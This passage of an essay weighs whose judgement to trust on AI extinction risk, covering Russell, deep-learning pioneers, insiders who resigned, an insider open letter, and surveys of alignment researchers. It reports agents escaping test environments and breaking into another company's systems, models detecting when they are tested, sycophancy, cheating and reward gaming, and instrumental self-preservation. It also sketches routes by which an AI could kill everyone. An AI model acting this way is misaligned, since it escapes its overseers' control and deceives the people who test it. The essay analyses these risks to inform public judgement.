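*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* treats AI as the study of agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, Russell said that the first edition set up this framework and then showed how earlier work fitted into it. Some researchers had built only part of an agent, and others had built whole agents for restricted settings. The framework is a large part of the case for breadth, since whether a system will pursue harmful aims is a question about agents. Planning and decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, also help answer that question.

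The same framework contained a mistake that Russell took years to see. In what he now calls the standard model, an agent is meant to maximise a measure of performance, such as by finding the shortest route or winning a game. This worked for nearly all the research of the time. He told ERR that it fails in the real world because people can't put everything they care about into one measure. For example, a cleaning robot that scores points for each gram of dirt it collects scores highest by tipping the dirt out and collecting it again. Russell said the first edition already contained examples of the problem, including one about an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner.

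Both sides can use this story. A scholar who thought in terms of agents and objectives could eventually state a general problem with AI, and he can apply it to systems he did not build. Russell says that current chatbots flatter users at the expense of truth because their training rewards them for pleasing the user, which is the same mistake. On the other hand, he and Norvig had an example of the problem in their own book and did not see its importance. Broad knowledge does little to protect a scholar from an error that a whole field shares. Russell told ERR that he couldn't remember a single computer science textbook of the period with a chapter on ethics, and that no lecturer had mentioned the subject during his doctorate.

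The book covers deep learning more fully than critics might expect. The latest edition appeared in 2020, and Russell says it already contained the foundations of large language models. It described how to build transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, and how to train them on huge collections of text. It also included samples from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. At that time, he recalled, a model could produce whole paragraphs that seemed sensible, but nobody expected them to be true.

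Russell and Norvig put the edition together in 2019, when, according to Russell, nobody was yet doing post-training and models did not reason. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and teach it to answer questions helpfully and politely. They then use feedback from people or other AI systems to make it refuse certain requests. A reasoning model works through a problem before it replies, which helps with questions that are too hard to answer immediately. The book also predates agents that break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026.

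Russell thinks a new edition would not need a very large update to cover post-training and reasoning, because researchers understand them in outline but have little detailed theory to teach. That may be right for students, but the omission is more serious for judging risk, because developers use post-training to try to give a model acceptable aims. A reader who knew only the 2020 edition would be well prepared to follow an argument about how language models become capable, but much less prepared to judge whether training will give those models harmful aims.

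Writing an accurate chapter about transformers also takes less expertise than training a transformer. The book's contents are good evidence that Russell and Norvig had interactional expertise in deep learning by 2019, which is more than the label "classical" suggests.

### What breadth adds, and what it misses

Russell's memory of an earlier boom shows how breadth can help. In the mid-1980s, expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, were in fashion. Some researchers kept working on neural networks, and Russell told ERR that there would be no large language models today if the field had abandoned them. Neural networks have since become the dominant method, so past booms are less clear evidence for scepticism than older scholars often suggest when they cite them as a reason to expect the present boom to disappoint.

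Independence from any one method may matter more. Russell finds it odd that engineers now train what are essentially circuits. Before general-purpose computers, people wired circuits by hand for particular calculations, and they gave this up once they could write programs. Engineers don't train programs because a small change usually stops a program from working, which makes gradual improvement very hard. He wonders whether someone could design a programming language without this weakness, and complains that the industry is rushing ahead with one idea instead of asking such questions.

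Knowledge of different approaches to AI helps in judging whether systems will become capable enough to be dangerous. Even if a sceptic shows that deep learning can't produce a reliable long-term planner, another method might. An engineer who has worked only in deep learning may be slow to consider what could replace it. A generalist is more likely to have alternatives in mind, but may overrate one after spending decades on it.

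The case against the generalists is strongest on harmful aims. In classical AI, a programmer wrote the goal down where anyone could read it. Scholars who learned the subject that way naturally think of the danger as a badly written goal, which is the danger Russell's criticism of the standard model addresses. In deep learning, engineers choose what to reward, but the network may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward during training. Even a perfectly written goal would not remove this further danger. People who train and test current models can look for such failures directly, and the laboratories don't publish everything they find. Scholars without that contact have to rely on reports, and if their intuitions come from classical systems, they may not know which reports to ask for.

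### The argument from success

Some people would discount scholars from outside deep learning for the simpler reason that their own methods never worked as well. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a 2023 online forum essay, asks how much to trust Hinton, LeCun and their fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio on AI risk. It favours them over most other sources because they backed neural networks when symbolic AI was dominant, persisted through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, and were right. By the same logic, it discounts Judea Pearl, who worked on Bayesian networks (diagrams of how uncertain facts depend on one another), and Mitchell, who worked on genetic algorithms. It argues that neither method has come close to deep learning's capabilities.

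The argument doesn't favor either side, since Pearl is worried about AI risk and Mitchell is not. It is also somewhat persuasive about capability, because someone who saw the promise of neural networks before the evidence was available may well have better instincts about how far they can go than someone who chose another method.

But the essay also gives good reasons to limit the credit. Hinton was drawn to neural networks because he thought in biological terms, while the essay attributes their success mainly to the richness of the representations they learn, which nobody understood well when the pioneers started. A commenter on the essay objects that copying the brain was a sensible bet because the brain is so capable. That is fair, but a sensible bet that succeeds for a partly different reason is weaker evidence of foresight. Many researchers were also betting on many methods, and the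 backers of whichever one succeeded would have looked wise afterwards.

The pioneers are not close to the frontier either. According to the essay, they had published only one major paper among them in the previous five years and knew less about the details of current models than the researchers who build them. A critic who dismisses Wooldridge or Norvig for lack of contact with frontier training would have to discount Hinton's views at least somewhat for the same reason.

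The most serious difficulty is that the pioneers disagree. Hinton and Bengio consider AI an existential risk and LeCun does not, although all three succeeded with the same method, so their success can't settle the matter. Nor does it qualify them to judge whether safeguards will hold or whether the damage would be permanent, just as designing a fast car doesn't make someone an authority on road deaths. Much of this is accepted in the essay, according to which there are no real experts on how AI will develop and any single expert should be given less weight here than on most other subjects.

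The essay's description of Mitchell is also out of date, because she has since tested current models. Her recent remarks are about safeguards. In September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), she complained that people describe AI in misleading human terms, and wrote of OpenAI's hacking incident that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". She may well be right, and her work on genetic algorithms is no reason to doubt it. But if competent engineers at a leading company can't build a safe test, that is a reason to think safeguards are more likely to fail.

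### Experts outside their own fields

The critics of senior generalists have in mind what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls trespassing. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he defines trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another where they are not. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and Peace and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat diseases and cure the common cold. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effect, Pauling accused them of fraud.

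Few cases are so clear, because many questions belong to several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. His example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which geologists, palaeontologists, climate scientists and oceanographers all study. On his account, an expert has enough of a field's evidence and enough of the skills for interpreting it. On a hybridized question, an expert in one field will usually lack some of another field's evidence or skills. Once she realises this, she has a reason to be less confident in her answer, unless she has a good defence.

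Whether AI will end in catastrophe clearly draws on several fields, so anyone who gives a single probability for it is judging partly outside their expertise. That includes frontier practitioners, alignment specialists and superforecasters. Senior generalists who rank present harms first are doing the same, because knowing how language models work doesn't equip them to predict how many voters a fake video will sway or how many jobs a company will cut. Political scientists and labour economists study such things, and workers whose employers monitor them know things about monitoring that no AI scholar does.

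Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, as an astronomer might say of astrology. An engineer makes this claim by saying that biology doesn't matter because a superhuman machine would find a way round any obstacle, but the engineer would need to know some biology to support it. Another defence is that evidence from the trespasser's own field already settles the question, but then she has to explain why informed people are still arguing about it.

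AI scholars are most likely to defend themselves by arguing that their skills transfer. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment, replicating one from 1908, in which boys fired BB guns at an underwater target. The researchers explained to one group that light bends at the surface, so the target is not where it appears to be. When the researchers changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who had heard no explanation, because they had learned a principle that still applied at the new depth.

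This is a useful test for both kinds of AI expert. If Russell is right that there is little detailed theory of post-training, then many frontier practitioners are like boys who have learned to hit the target at one depth. They are very good at what they have practised, but nobody knows how much of that skill will carry over to far more capable systems. The generalist has principles from the theory of agents, but these carry over only to the extent that the new systems behave like agents with stable aims. Neither expert can tell by introspection how well their knowledge is carrying over. Ballantyne cites research on how people judge their own thinking to explain why those who fail to transfer a skill often believe they have succeeded.

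He says it is often fine to investigate another field's questions, but a mistake to hold confident opinions about them. An expert can learn the missing field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when neuroscientists announced that free will was an illusion. She can also make a conditional claim, such as "if safeguards fail, the damage will be permanent", and let others judge whether the safeguards will fail. A biologist who gives only the 0.2 in the worked example, and does not multiply it, is not trespassing on computer security.

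In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley think that trespassers have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. But they think a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the existing debate very seriously. A listener can look for this by using Goldman's test of whether a speaker keeps answering the other side's points.

A harder criticism is that someone has to define the boundaries of expertise. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* rightly asks who gets to do so, though it unfairly summarises Ballantyne's paper as an argument for staying in one's lane. Yampolskiy's argument shows why this matters. He calls established AI researchers who doubt the risk the "wrong experts" because they don't work on AI safety, and says that someone who knows all about cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put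 emergency exits. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a researcher who concludes that a field's central problem is imaginary is unlikely to join it, so counting only the field's members as experts would exclude most sceptics in advance.

Other critics think AI companies are the ones who have limited who counts as an expert. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology know best about its dangers. It cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to how news coverage presents people as experts. Dividing the risk question into parts helps with this dispute because a listener can then ask what evidence and skills each part requires and ignore job titles. It doesn't end the dispute, because whoever chooses the parts influences which risks are considered. For instance, a division that starts with AI systems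 taking control from people leaves out the possibility that a society gradually hands control over.

### AI builders on pandemics and war

AI builders' expertise is weakest on whether the damage would be irreversible. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Coxon's account of the laboratories disconcerting and plausible, but thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do soon. According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus also said that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields from which they imagine it will come.

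Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, which advises on security policy. In a remark quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he said that forecasts of extinction look like the work of qualified people but are really "prophecies", because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to everyone's death. He had tried to work out whether they could. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes how he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

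Vermeer's team expected some people to survive a nuclear war, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was more worrying. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that the AI would also have to reach the communities that would isolate themselves.

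Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, because people could move, even to the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. AI would have to arrange their production without international monitors stopping it.

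The team concluded that, to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to, and says it isn't absurd to think that AI will one day kill everyone. The Los Angeles Times column makes him sound more dismissive than his own article does, because it claims his team thought extinction threats should probably be ruled out.

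RAND's study is useful because it replaces a vague fear with claims that specialists can check. A virologist can say whether the combination of pathogens is realistic, and an atmospheric chemist can check the tonnage of gas. An AI builder who thinks extinction would be easy ought to say which of these claims is wrong. But Vermeer is also answering a hybridized question, and his answer relies on an assumption about AI. His team analysed three known threats, and experts on those threats can't say what others a machine much cleverer than people might add. His complaint about untestable assumptions therefore also applies to confident reassurance.

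*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, argues that once people had lost control, an AI would not need to act quickly. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext, and if isolated communities survived the first attempt, it could keep trying indefinitely. This weakens the case that scattered survivors would save the species. Survival would not rule out an existential catastrophe either, since people might live permanently under an AI's control or, as *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes, never recover from a collapse.

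But the reply assumes that people who lost control would probably not regain it, and whether they could is much of the last part of the risk question. RAND's work on warheads and pathogens doesn't address that, and neither does experience training neural networks. Historians and political scientists are the people who have studied how rulers keep power and how their subjects sometimes take it back, but all of their cases involve human rulers, who eventually die and who depend on their subjects for food.

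## Comparing frontier practitioners and alignment specialists

Anyone who decides not to rely on senior generalists will probably turn to frontier practitioners, who train, test or direct work on frontier models, or to alignment specialists. Some people are both. Hubinger, for example, runs alignment research at Anthropic, so he knows the arguments about harmful aims and sees models before their release. Coxon was only a practitioner; he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

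### What insiders see first

Practitioners work with models before the public can use them, and they read test results that their companies may never release. This access doesn't always let them learn of a serious problem before outsiders do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face told the public about the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI didn't find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

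For about five weeks after that, they knew more than outsiders, because OpenAI's investigators could read what the agents had written to one another while outsiders had to rely on announcements. On 26 August, OpenAI published its report, and so did METR and Redwood, two outside groups that study AI safety. METR described how supposedly isolated agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. Anyone can now read and assess this evidence.

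People who have read it still disagree about the incident. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, give the most worrying interpretation. Paul Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that security experts think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic.

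A sceptic can fairly object to Christiano that the missing elements are most of what a takeover involves. Christiano can answer that the agents broke into another company without them, and that a more capable system might have them. Because this dispute is about future systems, neither the August reports nor experience working at OpenAI can settle it.

Outsiders still lack access to other inside knowledge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, according to Financial Express. No outsider can inspect those results. Independent testers see only what a company lets them see. Anthropic had not given its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to security organisations outside the United States, according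 to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, although the UK's AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Practitioners also know how well their companies' precautions work from day to day, which may matter more than any single result. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models escaped test environments run by other companies and got into real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' normal cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and mistakes in setting up the environments contributed. It later froze and overhauled part of its training infrastructure after finding that it was struggling to check new environments as fast as it created them. A professor who knows the theory of agents well could have been unaware of these problems as they happened.

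### Two insiders and a letter

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thinks their safety work is inadequate for the competitive pressure they are under, though Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon did not call it fake. Coxon says researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop.

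His claims vary widely in quality, and the best are his own observations. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) quotes him as saying that models "know when they're being tested", and that this is now a daily fact of working with them. Other researchers can check this claim, and it bears directly on whether safeguards will hold, because good behaviour in a test proves less if the model can tell it is being tested.

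Coxon also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He was well placed to hear what his colleagues think, though he may have talked most with those who shared his worries. He was answering what Goldman calls a secondary question, about what prominent people in the field believe, and those people could be sincere and still be wrong.

His claim about where the race will lead is a forecast, and his inside knowledge supports it less than a reader might assume. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he expects it to come under pressure to do so. He had also been there for only four months.

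Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Stanciuc also quotes him as saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. This remark probably deserves more weight than the percentage, because Hubinger leads that work and hardly anyone is better placed to say whether a plan exists. To estimate the probability of extinction, he also has to judge how soon superintelligence will arrive, whether someone will find a plan in time, and what happens if nobody does, and his job gives him much less of an advantage on those questions.

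The largest piece of insider testimony is the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies had signed it at its launch. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune (2026) soon counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who heads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

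Russell overstated the letter's message when he told NDTV that it said "very much the same thing" as the people who had resigned. The signatories wanted a way to slow down in case it becomes necessary, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.5% could sincerely support that. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, placed the need to pace progress "at some point in the future". Still, the letter makes it hard to argue that only a few malcontents are uneasy about the speed of development.

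The number of signatures is also difficult to interpret. Google alone employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier models, so it is hard to tell what share of the relevant staff signed. The signatories also didn't decide independently. An Anthropic employee risks little by signing a statement that his chief executive has signed. Colleagues can influence one another's probability estimates too. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocks AI company staff for presenting themselves as under-10% or over-10% people, and asks where the numbers come from. If staff largely take their numbers from one another, a hundred such estimates may be little more informative than a few.

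### Money and motive

Critics say these warnings are good for business. Asianet Newsable reports that Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, called the September warnings a "wave of PR" and suggested that the industry had used such scenarios before to influence regulation and get publicity. The investor Steve Eisman, who made money by predicting the 2008 financial crisis, said AI companies have no lasting advantage over their competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

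Two theories explain how AI companies could profit from warning about AI risk. The first is that warnings work as marketing, because a product that might overpower humanity sounds worth buying or investing in. The second is that warnings lead to rules that keep competitors out. If a law required $50 million of safety testing a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to close or sell itself. Both theories are plausible, and a company can profit from a warning that its leaders sincerely believe.

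Russell correctly replies that Altman and Turing warned about AI before they had anything to gain. OpenAI's valuation can't have been the original cause of Altman's belief. If anything, the belief may have led to the company, since someone who expects AI to become enormously powerful has more reason than most to start an AI company. But the belief can still serve Altman's interests now, because he chooses when to repeat the warning and which laws to recommend along with it. Turing's warning is even weaker evidence in current disputes. It shows that the idea is older than the industry, but Turing had no evidence about the systems that companies are training now.

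The marketing theory explains some speakers better than others. Mills reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and so gave up money in order to speak. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he stands to gain if frightening the public raises the value of AI companies and to lose if it leads to a slowdown. His sacrifice is a good reason to think he is sincere, but it is not evidence that his forecast is accurate. Hubinger's admission doesn't fit the theory well either, because companies rarely promote themselves by saying they don't know how to control their next product.

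People also have financial reasons to play the danger down. A company that admits its work might kill everyone invites regulation, lawsuits and awkward questions from customers. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers choose words for the press that "sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear in private. This is hearsay, and he named nobody, but there is older evidence that employees have felt unable to speak. In 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", The Hill reported, and six stayed anonymous. According to Engadget, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns and to stop using agreements that prevent criticism.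 Hubinger spoke under his own name in 2026 while working for Anthropic, so at least one company now tolerates some blunt remarks.

The people who want no slowdown also have interests. Asianet Newsable reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects a broad slowdown and calls safety an engineering problem. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train their models. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs an AI laboratory, thinks that competition and liability already give laboratories enough reason to be careful.

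The incentives to exaggerate risk and to play it down don't necessarily cancel out. They affect different people, and an executive may respond to one when addressing investors and to the other when addressing a court. Listeners can learn more from statements that go against the speaker's interests and from specific claims that others can check. By this standard, Coxon's remark about models recognising tests deserves much more weight than a chief executive's general talk of danger.

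### Builders who reject the warnings

Practical experience of AI does not always lead to alarm. Ng called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science". He accepts that AI poses real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wants the industry to work on "practical engineering problems" by improving its tests and safeguards. Sara Hooker said in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that extinction "isn't a credible risk". She worries about misinformation, about agents with access to people's bank accounts, and about who gets to use and build AI.

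Ng's and Hooker's roles need the same scrutiny as those of the senior generalists. Ng's past work at Google Brain and Coursera, the education company he co-founded, doesn't place him on a team that trains frontier models today. Hooker has worked with Google and co-founded the AI company Adaption. Unlike Wooldridge, both know deep learning from practice, but nothing in these descriptions suggests that they see the unpublished results Pachocki relies on. Hooker objects that a few large companies want to dictate the pace to everyone else. As a founder outside that group, she has a commercial reason to object, in addition to any principled ones.

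Ng's argument depends on whether engineers can find and fix dangerous failures. The usual method is to test a system, watch it fail and repair it, and this has made aeroplanes very safe. It requires failures that people notice and survive. If a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested, the engineers may not notice the failure. If the failure is a takeover, they will not get a second attempt. Ng could reply that this assumes a far more capable and devious system than anyone has built, and that engineers will have years of smaller failures to learn from. The July break-in partly supports both men's positions, since OpenAI's engineers failed to contain their agents and then learned a great deal from it.

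Hooker asks for evidence and points out that Altman thought GPT-2, which now seems quaint, was too dangerous to release. A false alarm is some reason to discount the next warning, although a fair count would include false reassurances too. She also makes a policy argument, that a slowdown would be "largely a cosmetic statement" because very capable models are already in circulation. If she is right that nobody can recall those models, any danger they pose is harder to contain.

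### What alignment specialists know

Alignment specialists know the arguments about harmful aims best, including the standard objections and the replies to them. One central idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A system told to design a vaccine and a system told to trade shares would both do better if nobody switched them off and they had more computers to use. Pointing out that nobody asked a system to want power is therefore a weak objection. A better one is that this reasoning applies only to systems that pursue goals persistently, and specialists will know the literature on that too.

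They also know the experiments. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, increasingly by cheating, lying and manipulating people. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer, so he understands the method he is criticising. According to Christiano and Wiblin, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That estimate applies only to that scenario, and a takeover need not kill everyone. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that he also sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

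People may go into alignment because they already fear AI, in which case their agreement that it is dangerous is weak evidence that it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some of the little data available on how knowledge of alignment relates to concern about AI risk.

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. He asked how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning, then how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

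Many respondents did not know the safety concepts. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 58% said the same of scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. 21% knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it, a figure that Field's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.

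The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

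Respondents who knew more about alignment were more concerned, as the AI Impacts surveys had found for people who had thought more about the risk. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 23% of the sample knew scalable oversight fairly well, so the 15% represents about four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. That accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared), though Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

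The safety researchers may be responsible for much of the link. They knew the terms and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, so even a few of them would create a correlation across the sample, even if knowledge made no difference among everyone else. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship on AI safety that funded Field's study.

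Recognising a term is also an imperfect measure of understanding. In the same survey, 43% had little or no familiarity with "empirical risk minimization", choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Most of them had presumably done this many times without using the name. Likewise, 51% expected a drive for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, although most had little or no knowledge of instrumental convergence, the theory that predicts it. A sceptic who has never heard of the theory may still have considered and rejected the idea.

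### The most worried experts

A survey from February 2026 found higher estimates among people who work in AI safety. The organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, compared with a median of 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers. But the summit's question had a deadline and covered every cause, including nuclear war, while AI Impacts asked only about AI.

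Most of the gap probably comes from who answered. The organisers invited leading figures from organisations that work on existential risk, and people who think the risk is negligible rarely lead such organisations. One critic added that the invitations favoured people from one intellectual circle, some of whom had read influential memos by its members before answering. An organiser thought many had answered before reading the memos.

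These experts also disagreed with one another. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. If studying the arguments reliably led people to one conclusion, their answers should have been closer together. Anyone who wants to defer to alignment specialists still has to decide which of them to believe.

### Does knowledge cause the concern?

If the arguments are good, people who read them will become worried, as someone might after reading about antibiotic resistance. Their worry is then evidence that should make everyone else more concerned.

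Self-selection can produce the same pattern without anyone learning anything. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 machine learning students, 200 fear an AI catastrophe and 800 do not. If 10% of the worried students and 1% of the others go into alignment, the field gains 20 worried people and 8 unworried ones. About 71% of its new members are then worried, compared with 20% of all the students.

In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts: a passage by Russell on alignment, an older warning about technology in general, a dramatic account of near-term AI, or a news article that did not mention extinction. He then asked for their opinions again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Only 87 people got beyond the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment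 could have detected only a large effect. It is evidence against the idea that a single good passage converts sceptics, but we can infer little from it about the effect of a year's study.

Some careers fit the view that knowledge raises concern. Hinton and Bengio made public warnings about extinction a major part of their work only around 2023, after decades in deep learning, so they can't have chosen the field out of fear of it. But LeCun had a similar career and was not persuaded. Researchers who consider the arguments and remain unconcerned are also much less likely to make the news.

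Philosophy offers a parallel. David Bourget and David Chalmers have surveyed professional philosophers and found that most specialists in the philosophy of religion accept or lean towards theism, while most philosophers overall accept or lean towards atheism. The specialists know the arguments about God's existence better than their colleagues do, yet few atheists in other branches of philosophy see this as a reason to convert. They tend to assume that religious people are drawn to the subject. Anyone who discounts philosophers of religion for this reason should also discount alignment specialists, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way.

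The parallel with religion is somewhat imperfect. Many people acquire a religion from their parents, long before they meet a philosophical argument for it. Few of today's alignment specialists grew up in families that feared AI, so most must have become worried through something they read or heard, which may well have been an argument. If so, part of what looks like self-selection is earlier persuasion. Alignment researchers can also run experiments whose results might count against their views, such as checking whether a model cheats, whereas the evidence about God changes slowly if at all. Still, people can pick up a fear of AI from novels, films or friends, and experiments on present models leave plenty of room for interpretation. The parallel is therefore a reason to discount the specialists' agreement without ignoring it.

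Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring opinions before anyone has studied the subject. An alignment course with more applicants than places could choose its students by lottery. The researchers would ask all applicants, including students who later dropped out, to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe anonymously at the start and again a year later. If knowledge raises concern, applicants who won a place should become more worried than those who didn't. Both groups should start out worried and change equally little if self-selection explains everything.

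That design has a weakness, because a course might persuade people through one-sided reading or the company of worried classmates. A better study would pay machine learning researchers with no particular interest in the subject to spend several months on it. Some would read the best alignment research, some the best criticism of it, and some both. Those who read both would be the most informative, since an increase in their concern would be hard to attribute to a biased reading list. The study would have to be much larger than Field's, with about 175 people in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but worth knowing about.

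Alignment specialists are also accused of self-interest, because their grants and jobs depend on other people believing the problem is serious. The February survey is partial evidence against this. When asked where the field should direct more resources, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Only 15% picked technical safety research as one of the areas most in need of significant extra investment, ranking it tenth of fourteen. People who were mainly protecting their budgets would have answered differently. But the question didn't make clear whether the total budget was fixed, and many of those present run or advise organisations that work on policy and advocacy, areas that ranked near the top.

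### What a senior generalist lacks, and what he has

Unlike frontier practitioners, senior generalists at universities do not know what unreleased models can do, how often those models misbehave in testing, or whether a company's precautions are keeping up. They usually learn these things when the company publishes them, if it ever does. Unlike alignment specialists, they may not know the best version of the argument that AI systems could have harmful aims, or the experiments that support it. Field's respondents were competent researchers, but most could not have explained instrumental convergence.

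Both groups can lack the generalist's knowledge of other approaches to AI. In Field's survey, the safety researchers were also less familiar than other respondents with some technical ideas in machine learning, such as Markov random fields, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another. A specialist who knows the arguments about superintelligence well may therefore depend on others to judge whether present methods can produce it. Only 27% of Field's sample thought they could, although the survey predates the advances of 2026.

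Some generalists are also free of the pressures that affect the other groups. Wooldridge and Mitchell hold academic posts and don't need an AI company's valuation to rise, and neither entered the field out of fear of AI. Norvig doesn't have the same financial independence because he works at Google. Self-selection affects generalists too, but in the opposite direction. A student who thought in 1980 that AI would end in disaster had a good reason to study something else, and someone who has taught AI for forty years may find it painful to conclude that it threatens everyone.

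The generalist can now learn much of what he lacks by reading. He can read the August reports on the Hugging Face break-in in a few days and the main alignment arguments in a few weeks. A listener can check whether he has read them by asking what he thinks would stop a more capable group of agents from going further than the agents in the break-in did. If he answers only that chatbots have no desires, he probably hasn't read them.

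## Checking who has predicted well

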